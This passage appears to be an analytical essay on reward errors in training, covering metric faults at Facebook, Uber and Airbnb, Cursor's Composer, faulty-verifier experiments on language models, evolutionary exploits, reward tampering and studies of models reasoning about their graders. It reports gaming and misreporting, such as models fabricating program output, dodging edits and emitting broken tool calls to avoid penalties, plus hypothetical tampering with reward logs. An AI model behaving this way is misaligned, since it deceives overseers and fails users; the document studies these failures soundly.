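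Suppose a video plays automatically for 1,000 people as they scroll. 400 leave after one second, and 600 watch for an average of 20 seconds. The total is 12,400 seconds, or 12.4 per person. Dividing by only the 600 plays that lasted at least three seconds gives 20.7 seconds, which is 67% too high. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook told the advertising group Publicis that the overstatement was between 60 and 80%. If each person played the video once, this means that between 56 and 63% of plays lasted at least three seconds.

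Techdirt's *Facebook Video Metrics Crossed The Line* (2016) argues that either denominator would have been fair if Facebook had applied the same filter to the time. The error lay in adding up the seconds of everyone and sharing them among the people who stayed. As a reward, this average would favour videos that most people skip:

- One video holds 900 of 1,000 people for 15 seconds, and the rest leave after one second. The true average is 13.6 seconds and the faulty one 15.1.
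- Another holds only 200 people, for 20 seconds, and 800 leave after one second. The true average is 4.8 seconds and the faulty one 24.

The bug causes only part of this reversal. An average that used views consistently would also put the second video ahead, by 20 seconds to 15, because it excludes everyone who left. Optimizing for a legitimate definition can therefore give nearly as bad a result as optimizing for a broken one.

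Facebook did not charge advertisers by this average, but Bailey (2016), in *Facebook apologizes to advertisers for counting error*, reports analysts' view that agencies may have used it to plan campaigns and to divide their spending between Facebook and its competitors. An agency that did so was using the faulty number as its reward. Facebook later changed another video metric. According to Social Media Today, rewatched seconds had counted towards three-second and ten-second views, so someone who watched the same opening three seconds several times could be counted as a ten-second view. A policy that chose videos for their ten-second views could have gained by choosing clips that made people rewind.

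### Central metric systems

Large companies have tried to remove such differences by storing each definition in one place. Uber's effort began with a discrepancy in "Shopping Sessions", a count of riders' sessions in its app. For the same city and period, one internal tool showed 6.53 million and another 6.20 million, a difference of about 5%. *The Journey Towards Metric Standardization* (Yu, Wu and Wang, 2021) traces the difference to the second tool's stale filters, which missed some of the states a rider can be in during a session.

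In the same account, two Uber teams defined "completed trips" separately. An operations team used a query over 18 months of stored data for a daily dashboard, while pricing engineers computed their own version from a different database for real-time services. Both were valid for their purpose, but it was hard to check that they agreed. Uber's engineers worked through more than 10,000 metrics with over 30 teams, and their system, uMetric, separates the parts of a definition. A "view" presents source data from one or more databases as a single dataset, the metric defines the calculation, and the person or program requesting the number supplies the filters. The software also compares new definitions with existing ones to find duplicates, and committees settle disputes over important metrics.

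By 2015, different teams at Airbnb were reporting different numbers, and a fix to one table did not reach the tables that others had built from it, according to *Democratizing Metrics at Airbnb* (Xie and Mao, 2022). Airbnb's system, Minerva, lets staff define a metric once and use it everywhere. A metric consists of an expression and a filter, so "bookings in France" is the sum of bookings where the country is France. By 2022, Minerva held more than 30,000 metrics. Its first version computed metrics in advance, and staff who needed something it had not computed sometimes rewrote the metric from scratch, bypassing the shared definition.

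When a policy is trained on a metric, a central system makes it easier to find out who uses the metric's definition, but it does not determine which definition is a good reward. Two users of uMetric can still request the same metric with different filters, and a bad change to a central definition reaches a policy as quickly as a dashboard. Neither company's account includes measurements of how its system affected the behaviour of trained models.

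### Composer's clarifying questions

In the case of Cursor's Composer, a definition did change what a model learned. Part of the model's reward came from the edits it made to users' code. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid over-eager edits, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Editing rates fell steeply until the team noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

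The post does not describe the quirk, but one reward that would produce this pattern computes its baseline only from edits and lets questions add nothing to the update. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, and that there are four equally common kinds of request, on which users keep 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of edits. The average rewards are 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the overall average is 0.2. The two hardest kinds fall below that average, so training replaces those edits with questions. The remaining edits average 0.6, which puts the 70% kind below average, and the model starts asking questions there too. In the end it edits only on the easiest requests.

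During this slide, the share of edits that users keep rises from 60% to 90%, while the share of requests that end in a kept edit falls from 60% to 22.5%. The two metrics differ only in their denominator, but a team that tracked only the first would think the model was improving.

In customer support, a clarifying question raises the same issue. Under Fin's rules, a conversation in which the customer never answers such a question has no resolution state, and Intercom doesn't charge for it. That is sensible for billing, but anyone training on the data would have to decide whether "no state" means a reward of 0 or no example. Suppose the invented assistant receives an ambiguous ticket. If it guesses immediately, it solves 30% of such tickets and half of the other customers leave in silence, so the log counts 65% as resolved. If it asks first, 40% of customers never reply. Among those who do,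 it solves 80% of tickets and half of the other customers leave in silence, so the log counts 90% as resolved. Asking is the better choice because it solves 48% of all tickets, compared with 30% for guessing. But if "no state" means a reward of 0, asking earns an average of only 0.54, compared with 0.65 for guessing. If those conversations are left out, asking earns 0.90.

If an abandoned conversation earns 0, however, questions average only 0.54, and the assistant learns to guess. If the system deletes abandoned conversations, questions average 0.90, and the assistant learns to ask. But then it has no reason to stop asking on clear tickets, because an immediate answer that solves 80% of them also shows 90% in the log, and the customers who left after a needless question are missing from the data.

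### A logging fault or a badly specified goal

Composer's case is well described as a badly specified goal. Nothing in the published account suggests that Cursor's software recorded an event wrongly. When Composer asked a question, the log correctly showed no edit, and a perfect record of every keystroke would have produced the same reward. Cursor fixed the reward function, not data collection. On this reading, any pipeline would have the same problem, because designers cannot write down everything users want. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, takes this view of open-ended work. It describes users' intent as diverse and underspecified, and a reward model as a "static, lossy proxy" for it.

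One can argue that this is a logging fault, because a rule that scores edits and ignores questions in effect drops every request that ended without the work the user had asked for. This affects the optimizer in almost the same way as Cursor's earlier practice of discarding invalid tool calls, and Jackson and colleagues call the questions "a subtler version" of that problem. The missing outcomes could also have been recorded in principle, since Cursor already collected signals such as dissatisfied follow-up messages.

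A workable test for a logging error is whether the software departed from a definition that its designers had settled on. Facebook's average was clearly an error by this test, since the company had an intended formula and the code computed another. The two help desk queues each follow their own rule, so neither is in error, and the mistake is to treat their numbers as one reward. For Composer, the published facts suggest a badly specified goal, though the word "quirk" could also describe a penalty that Cursor meant to apply and did not. The distinction affects the repair, because Facebook could correct its code to match the formula, whereas a company whose formula is incomplete must first decide what a question is worth.

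## What happened when models were trained on rewards with known errors

The controlled evidence on what a learning policy does with a known fault comes from language models rewarded by automatic checkers. These programs compare a final answer with the right one, or run generated code against a set of tests, and usually give a reward of 1 or 0. Cursor, Facebook and Microsoft described their faults afterwards, without a parallel run on a correct log. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately added faults to MSN data, but only in a fixed log.

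A checker that accepts a wrong answer makes the same kind of error as a log that shows an unsolved ticket as resolved. Either error can be random or depend on what the policy does. But a checker responds within seconds, while a log may take days. Most checkers also give identical answers identical verdicts, whereas the same reply can solve one customer's problem and not another's. Experimenters who know the right answers can also watch accuracy fall while the faulty reward rises, which a company that has only its log cannot do.

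### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers can be computed exactly. They used two models from different developers, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. At each of 500 training steps, the model answered 64 new questions four times each, and a variant of GRPO compared the four answers to each question. They repeated the training with checkers that each made one kind of error, then tested every trained model on 500 new sums with exact scoring.

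| Checker used in training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a certain formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
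| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning. Qwen lost at most 3.4 points, but OLMo lost 13.5 when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Egashira and colleagues call this a delay, but a team with a fixed training budget would still end up with a worse model.

Systematic false negatives had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept answering in English but added repetitive words that caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic.

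Systematic false positives did lasting damage. By about step 50, a checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. All four answers to a question then usually earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from and its accuracy stalled. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the model opened its answers with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, so its accuracy also stalled at a middling level.

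When the checker rewarded the word "python", the model lost the skill during training. It wrote text that looked like Python code, made up the program's output, and reported that number, rather than simply adding the word to an otherwise normal answer. In one example it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Training reinforced the whole style of answer in which the word usually appears, although the checker rewarded only the word itself.

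The pattern held across three repetitions with different random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run on a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that fault had no effect on it.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger to explain why one word stalled training and another ruined it. They score every answer with the exact checker, subtract the average score of the answers to the same question, and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. The conditional advantage is the average result over the answers that contain the trigger.

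If one of four answers is right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage for this question is the average of those two values, about 0.58. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers.

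The researchers then did about 60 more training runs, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They chose phrases that the untrained model already used in 5 to 15% of its answers. Four of these runs show the range of outcomes.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
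| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Rewarding "to the result" made the model announce each addition in those words, which did not harm the sum but gave the model little incentive to improve. Rewarding "reason step by" made it repeat its instructions and never give an answer. "Let me verify" also appeared mostly in worse answers, but it was rarer, and the model stopped using it before it became common.

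An answer with the rewarded phrase always earns 1, so using the phrase should increase the average reward as long as honest answers sometimes fail. The phrase adds 0.8 when honest answers succeed 20% of the time, but only 0.1 when they succeed 90% of the time. The model probably fails to pick up a rare phrase because it learns arithmetic first, which leaves the phrase with little advantage. These runs lasted at most 300 steps, so they can't show whether such a phrase would return in much longer training.

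The four runs don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the damage follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. "Let me verify" ended best, but its product (about −0.008) lies between those of "reason step by" (−0.017), which ended worst, and "add the first" (0.011), which stalled. Frequency and conditional advantage both matter, but they interact.

### Why the initial error rate predicted little

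The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were almost equally common at the start, so the two checkers initially had a similar number of chances to make errors. One run ended at 0.68 and the other at 0.02. Counting errors before training would have given little reason to prefer either checker.

Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the near-miss checker accepted, so that it accepted errors only above the right answer, or only below it. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet models trained on it ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided range seems to have pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas accepting errors on both sides had pushed it in opposite directions.

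A checker's initial error rate describes its performance on an untrained model's answers. Training changes those answers, which changes the error rate. The size of the change depends on how easily the model can produce answers in the rewarded range. When the checker accepted any answer of a certain length, the model mostly failed to hit that length reliably, and in most of these runs the checker accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers. The checker did more harm when the rewarded length was about 300, close to the length that answers reach under correct training anyway.

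The effect also depended on how often the trigger was rewarded. When "python" received a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the fault, and learning was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the reason, because conditional advantage uses the exact checker's scores and does not depend on how often the faulty checker gives a reward.

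The threshold for an exploitable error explains this better. An answer in the "python" style is almost never right, so its average reward is roughly the chance that the fault occurs. An average reward of 0.5 is higher than the untrained model's success rate of about 0.2, but lower than what honest answers earn once their accuracy passes 50%. If the "python" style has not become dominant by then, further training removes it.

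### Gaps in a real test suite

Egashira and colleagues designed their faults to be easy to study, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined faults that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python programming tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, so a wrong program can pass them all. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

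Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks in two ways. One group of runs earned its reward from the original tests and the other from the extra tests. Everything else was identical, including the five random seeds. Each run lasted 400 steps. Before the main runs, Zhang registered the analysis plan and decided that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points on new problems would count as small.

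The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 problems outside the training set, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind. The 90% interval for that gap is −0.42 to 0.74, well inside the registered margin.

The model also did not learn to exploit the gaps. Among rewarded programs, the share that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no reliable trend. Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size, and then ran both for 800 steps. The share did not grow in those runs either.

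Zhang's explanation is that training selected errors the models already made. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from each untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with higher counts tended to receive more false rewards later, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the Qwen model. On 9 of the 11 most persistent gaps, the untrained models' falsely passing programs gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.

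Training could still reinforce only wrong code on a task. When at least one of the eight programs written for a task passed the original tests, there was about a 12% chance that every passing program was a false positive, and the whole positive update then went to wrong answers. Even so, the model evidently did not develop a habit of writing wrong code. A likely reason is that each gap in the tests accepts particular wrong programs for one task. "Certainly" worked on every question in the arithmetic experiment, so every question reinforced it, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task is useless on the next.

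The result is weaker than its headline suggests, because the models had little learning to damage. Both groups improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points, the upper limit Zhang's analysis allows, would be a quarter to a half of those gains. The rewards were also less faulty than they looked. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and found that only 47.57% were wrong programs. Most of the others came from causes such as defective extra tests or mismatched conventions.

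On the 47 new tasks whose original tests had gaps, the Qwen models trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower. Five tasks account for 60% of that difference, and the DeepSeek models trained on the original tests scored higher, so the difference may be due to chance. The longer Llama runs had roughly a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points in the share of false positives. Zhang makes no claim about larger models, longer training or longer tasks.

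### How much random error training can tolerate

Several studies have reported that reinforcement learning can still work when many rewards are randomly wrong. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the reward for a random 40% of questions. The model's score on a standard test still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Training collapsed when they reversed the reward for 50% of questions.

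The theory based on *J* predicts this boundary, since reversing half of all rewards makes *J* zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows why reversing the reward for a whole question is a mild kind of error. If every answer to a question has its reward flipped, each answer's advantage changes sign but keeps its size. If this happens to each question with probability *p*, the average update is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, before any clipping (a common limit on the size of updates). At 40%, the average update is a fifth of the correct size and still points in the right direction.

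In Plesner and colleagues' own experiments on MBPP with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, average scores stayed within 1 point of the clean result at up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse than the clean result to 1.8 points better. Zhang cites this work for a tolerance of up to 15% noise, but Plesner and colleagues decline to name a general threshold.

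Errors that affect answers one at a time seem to do more harm. With 10% noise in these experiments, flipping the results for all the answers to a question together made almost no difference, while flipping results for individual answers lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points. Individual flips can change which answer looks best within a group, whereas flipping the whole group can do so only by reversing the entire ranking. However, most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, and Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips only to slow training.

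Tolerance for reward errors also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although *J* was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues suggest that tolerance comes from reasoning ability the model acquired before reinforcement learning. They also rewarded Qwen for using phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking its answers. Its score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer.

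Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the optimistic reading. They found that some answers were correct in training data that earlier work had described as 100% wrong. After they removed these, models trained on wrong answers did 8 to 10% worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. Real human labelling mistakes in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

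Gupta and Joshi explain the disagreement by the type of error. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, whereas the wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's data came from the model's own mistakes. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, and the model is already inclined to give that answer. But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also tested replacing right answers with the model's most common wrong one, and results stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of the answers replaced. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as close to normal, since Zhu and Kang found a loss of only about 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong.

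### Where the two experiments fit among 58 studies

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi classify the errors in Egashira and colleagues' "python" and "Certainly" runs as ones a policy can exploit, and those in Zhang's test suite as systematic errors it cannot. In the studies they reviewed, exploitable errors led to plateaus or collapse. Errors that the policy could not trigger either stayed bounded or gradually reduced accuracy, as in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

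Reward errors that nobody planted can also cause collapse. Some teams use a second language model to judge answers, and these judges have weaknesses that a model can exploit on almost any question. In a study by Zhao and colleagues that the survey covers, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with a small language model, the reward it gave kept rising while the true score fell. They ran this only once and can't say which of the judge's errors was responsible.

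The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) against checkers with known errors, only audits of such checkers. In one audit, an automated attacker got a known-wrong fix accepted on 28.5% of sampled tasks from a benchmark of real software repairs. Composer is an agent, so Cursor's account of its training describes a setting that the controlled experiments did not test, though without their controls.

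### From checkers to logged outcomes

The difference between random errors and errors that the policy can trigger should carry over to logs, because it comes from how the update is calculated, not from anything specific to arithmetic. The initial error rate should also be a weak guide for logs. The "python" result probably carries over too. If a fault at the invented help desk marked tickets as resolved whenever the reply contained the word "restart", the assistant might well learn to send restart instructions for every problem, not just to add the word.

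Logging faults are also more like "Certainly" than the gaps in MBPP. A page that logs a second event when it reloads, or a date that changes at 16:00 in Los Angeles, comes from code that many tickets share. One habit can therefore trigger the fault repeatedly, which was probably not possible in Zhang's experiment. Zhang's finding of no growth is good evidence about faults scattered over separate tasks, but much weaker evidence about a fault in shared logging code. A live system may also train for far longer than 800 steps.

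A fault that fires half the time was harmless because honest accuracy on the task could rise to about 90%, so it may not be harmless on other tasks. On hard support tickets, where even the best reply rarely succeeds, exploiting such a fault would easily earn more reward than replying honestly.

A missed success may do more than delay learning. Qwen lost little by switching to Chinese because the researchers cared only about the final number, but a customer who writes in English would consider the same switch a failure. In customer support, behaviour that avoids a logging fault may be worse for the customer, and the log would not show it.

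The tolerance of random flips is uncertain for a different reason. The mildest results came from flipping the rewards for all answers to a question together. A live system usually sends each customer one reply, so its errors affect replies individually. Customers also add randomness, which would slow the learning of both good and bad habits. Training on millions of tickets could still average much of this out, but it would then also pick up smaller advantages from a fault.

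Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional correct feedback helps, by switching between the faulty checker and the exact one during training. When they used the exact checker at one step in ten, models that would have plateaued mostly improved later instead. Preventing the "python" collapse took the exact checker at every second step, and even then the model in most cases kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. The equivalent for the help desk would be phoning customers about up to half of the tickets used in training, and their answers would arrive days after the replies they were meant to correct.

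## How an optimizer exploits a fault without intending to

Nobody told the arithmetic models that the checker rewarded the word "python", yet they learned to write it. People who describe such cases often use the language of cheating, but the result follows from four premises that mention no goal, belief or plan. Take the invented help desk and the fault that logs "resolved" twice when a page reloads:

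1. Behaviour varies. The same login ticket sometimes gets written steps and sometimes a link.
2. Some variants happen to trigger a fault. A link takes the customer out of the chat, and the page reloads when the customer returns.
3. The fault raises the logged reward of those variants above that of the alternatives.
4. The optimizer makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, and the behaviour still triggers the fault when it recurs.

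Links therefore become more common, and so does the double counting. This is the argument for natural selection applied to a log. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution (replication, variation and differences in fitness), none of which requires foresight.

A simple script meets all the conditions. Suppose the help desk keeps 20 reply templates, and every week a script deletes the ten with the lowest resolution rates and copies the ten with the highest. One template contains the link, and double counting always gives it the highest rate. After one week there are two copies of it, then four, eight and 16, and after the fifth week all 20 templates are copies of it. The script stores only the text of each template and its resolution rate. It has no information about pages, reloads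 or events, so it cannot contain a description of the fault.

The argument proves that exploitation does not require intent, but it doesn't rule out intent in a given case, because a policy that understood the fault would also score higher and spread. Any of its premises can also be false. For example, if the double counting depended on the customer's phone rather than the reply, copying the reply would not reproduce it.

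### Optimizers with no model of their evaluator

Evolutionary search is a good test of the argument because its parts are simple enough to inspect. It keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each with a formula called the fitness function, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best.

Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve software that brakes a landing aircraft. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software sets the brake pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Almost at once, the search produced controllers that seemed nearly perfect, even for heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the simulator's force calculation overflowed, meaning the number grew too large for the computer to store, and the force sometimes came out as zero. Zero force puts no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so these controllers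 received a perfect score.

Feldt's papers from the period don't report this exploit. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes 80 controllers with ordinary failures, of which the best failed 392 of 10,000 simulated landings and the worst 3,609. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) covers 400 controllers, and its description of the experiment doesn't mention an overflow either. Both papers place the system on a runway, whereas Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier. Lehman and colleagues' heading also calls the fault a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers normally become infinite when they overflow, while integers roll over. Feldt co-authored the 2018 collection, so the account is first-hand, but he gave it some twenty years later and its details are uncertain.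 In the 1998 paper, he warns that errors in the evaluation environment would affect every program, and calls that environment "a single point of failure".

Each published controller is a tree of mostly arithmetic operations. The trees have 100 nodes on average, and the smallest has 17. A controller takes in readings such as the length of cable unrolled and the speed of the drum, but not the score, and returns a brake pressure. If the 1997 controllers were similar, they could not have represented the simulator or its fault.

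The Q\*bert case is better documented. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each iteration, the method makes 798 copies of the current network, adds random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters, and has each copy play one game. It then moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest scorers. In Q\*bert, a game about hopping between platforms, one trained network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points.

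After one hour of training, none of the three Q\*bert runs averaged more than 8,000 points. After five hours, they averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The trick was also unreliable, as the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starts.

The update rule uses only the order of the scores, so by the published formula the best of the 798 networks gets about 8% of the weight whether it wins by ten points or by a million. The method receives no information about why a network won, so it exploited the fault without any information about the cause. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that they don't know why the game behaved as it did.

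Lehman and colleagues collected similar cases from simulated creatures. In Karl Sims's experiments, errors in the simulator's physics accumulated at high speed, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts, which drove them through the water unrealistically fast. In later work by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, and creatures with only a few cells evolved. During a long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed them back up, so the creatures vibrated across the floor. Like a logging fault that affects only long conversations, this fault depended on a property that selection could change, in this case the number of cells.

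The editors chose the collection's 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and they were looking for surprises. The collection is good evidence that optimizers with no model of their evaluator exploit faults, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Faults, badly chosen goals and tampering

"Reward hacking" is any behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designers did not want. The fix depends on which of three causes made the reward high.

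In Q\*bert, the policy used a fault already present in the game's code, which awarded points that normal play does not earn. Correcting the code would remove those points.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a badly chosen goal. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. The game had counted every target correctly, so the designers needed a different reward, not better recording. Another Q\*bert network in Chrabaszcz and colleagues' experiments also exploited a badly chosen goal. It repeatedly jumped off the platform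 to lure an enemy to its death, because the points for the kill were enough to earn back the lost life.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, and excludes the mere gaming of a reward function. In one of its hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update and replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. The original function may have had no fault. The paper distinguishes changing the function from corrupting the information that reaches it. At the help desk, the first would be rewriting the rule that counts resolved tickets, and the second would be sending the log a "Solved" event that no customer had caused.

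### Borderline cases

Suppose the assistant can attach diagnostic files to its replies, and a large file overloads the server that records outcomes. The server stops for an hour, and every outcome from that hour is lost. An unsolved ticket scores −1, while a solved or lost one scores 0. Although the server already had this weakness, recording worked until the assistant broke it, and the outage changes the reward for other replies too. Under the definition of Everitt and colleagues, this is tampering, because the agent has influenced the information that the reward function receives. The definition applies whether or not the agent knows it has done so.

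Selection alone could produce these outages. If customers usually respond within the hour, a reply with a large file nearly always prevents its own outcome from being logged and scores 0, however bad the reply is. Written steps solve 60% of tickets and average −0.40, so the large file has an advantage of 0.40 while outages are rare. Once outages fill half the day, written steps average −0.20, halving the advantage. If outages fill the whole day, every reply scores 0, so the advantage is gone and the scores no longer show which replies work.

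GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. In one experiment, described by Lehman and colleagues, it scored candidate programs by comparing their output with target answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the target files when it ran, and from then on the test gave every candidate a perfect score. Since all of them now scored the same, the deletion gave that candidate no lasting advantage. A single random variant ruined the measurement without any selection for the behaviour.

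In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one entry was an evolved neural network that often played moves extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network caused its opponents to fail, but the tournament rules awarded the win correctly, so this was not tampering.

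Persuasion is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes", and they would count this as tampering if the intended task was to show useful content. By the same reasoning, an assistant that learned to pressure customers into clicking "Solved" would be tampering with its reward, even though every program at the help desk worked as designed and there was no logging error.

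### When the policy is a language model

An aircraft controller with 100 nodes is too small to form an intention to cheat. But a large language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, reward functions and software bugs, and it may represent its own training process. If so, it could also represent the fault.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provides evidence for this objection. It examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run that included no safety training. On tasks designed to bring out reasoning about the grader, the process that scores the model, two of these versions reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42%.

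The same study summarises results from Anthropic's models. In training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness about 5% of the time. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. But a model can represent a grader without representing a particular fault in it.

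Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it would avoid a negative reward if it "deliberately emitted" a broken tool call. Their post is good evidence that Composer learned to respond with broken calls to tasks it was likely to fail. It includes no reasoning text or test that would show what the model knew about the training pipeline, and ordinary updates on the remaining examples can produce the same pattern. To confine the broken calls to hard tasks, Composer needed some internal signal that a task was hard, but it could have had that signal without knowing that the pipeline discarded the calls. "Deliberately" is accurate if it means only that the calls were no longer random slips. Composer may also have broken calls because it knew this would avoid the negative reward, but nothing published establishes this.

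Several results suggest that training mostly strengthens what a model already does. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Before training, Zhang's models already wrote wrong programs of the kind that the original tests later rewarded. Zhang also cites a 2026 study by Zhou, in which training against a language model acting as judge inflated the judge's scores. Picking the best of several answers from an unchanged model produced the same inflation, so selection alone was enough to cause it. Still, finding a behaviour in a model before training shows only that training did not have to create it. A model could begin with an accidental habit and later use it knowingly.

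Training can also select for reasoning about reward. *Physics of RL*, a post with a simple mathematical model, divides training attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that just do the task. Either route can in principle reach perfect performance. Training on one kind of task favours reasoning about reward only if it starts with an advantage in skill or improves much faster. Training on many varied tasks favours it more, provided that the habit of reasoning about reward and the skill of using it carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post calls its own assumptions unrealistic and has no experiments to confirm them. If its account is roughly right, a help desk that trains a small model on one log will probably get a narrow habit, while a company that starts with a large model already trained on thousands of tasks may inherit one that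 reasons about graders.

If both routes earn the same reward, training does not favour either. According to *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, later learning can then exaggerate whichever behaviour the model started with. Two companies' models could therefore end up with the same exploit of the same fault by different routes.

A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* distinguishes whether a policy plans ahead from whether its behaviour affects the grading process or it treats that process as fixed. All four combinations are possible. A policy might interfere slightly with its reward by chance, be reinforced for it, and end up interfering reliably without ever having planned to.

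### Observations that tell selection from intent

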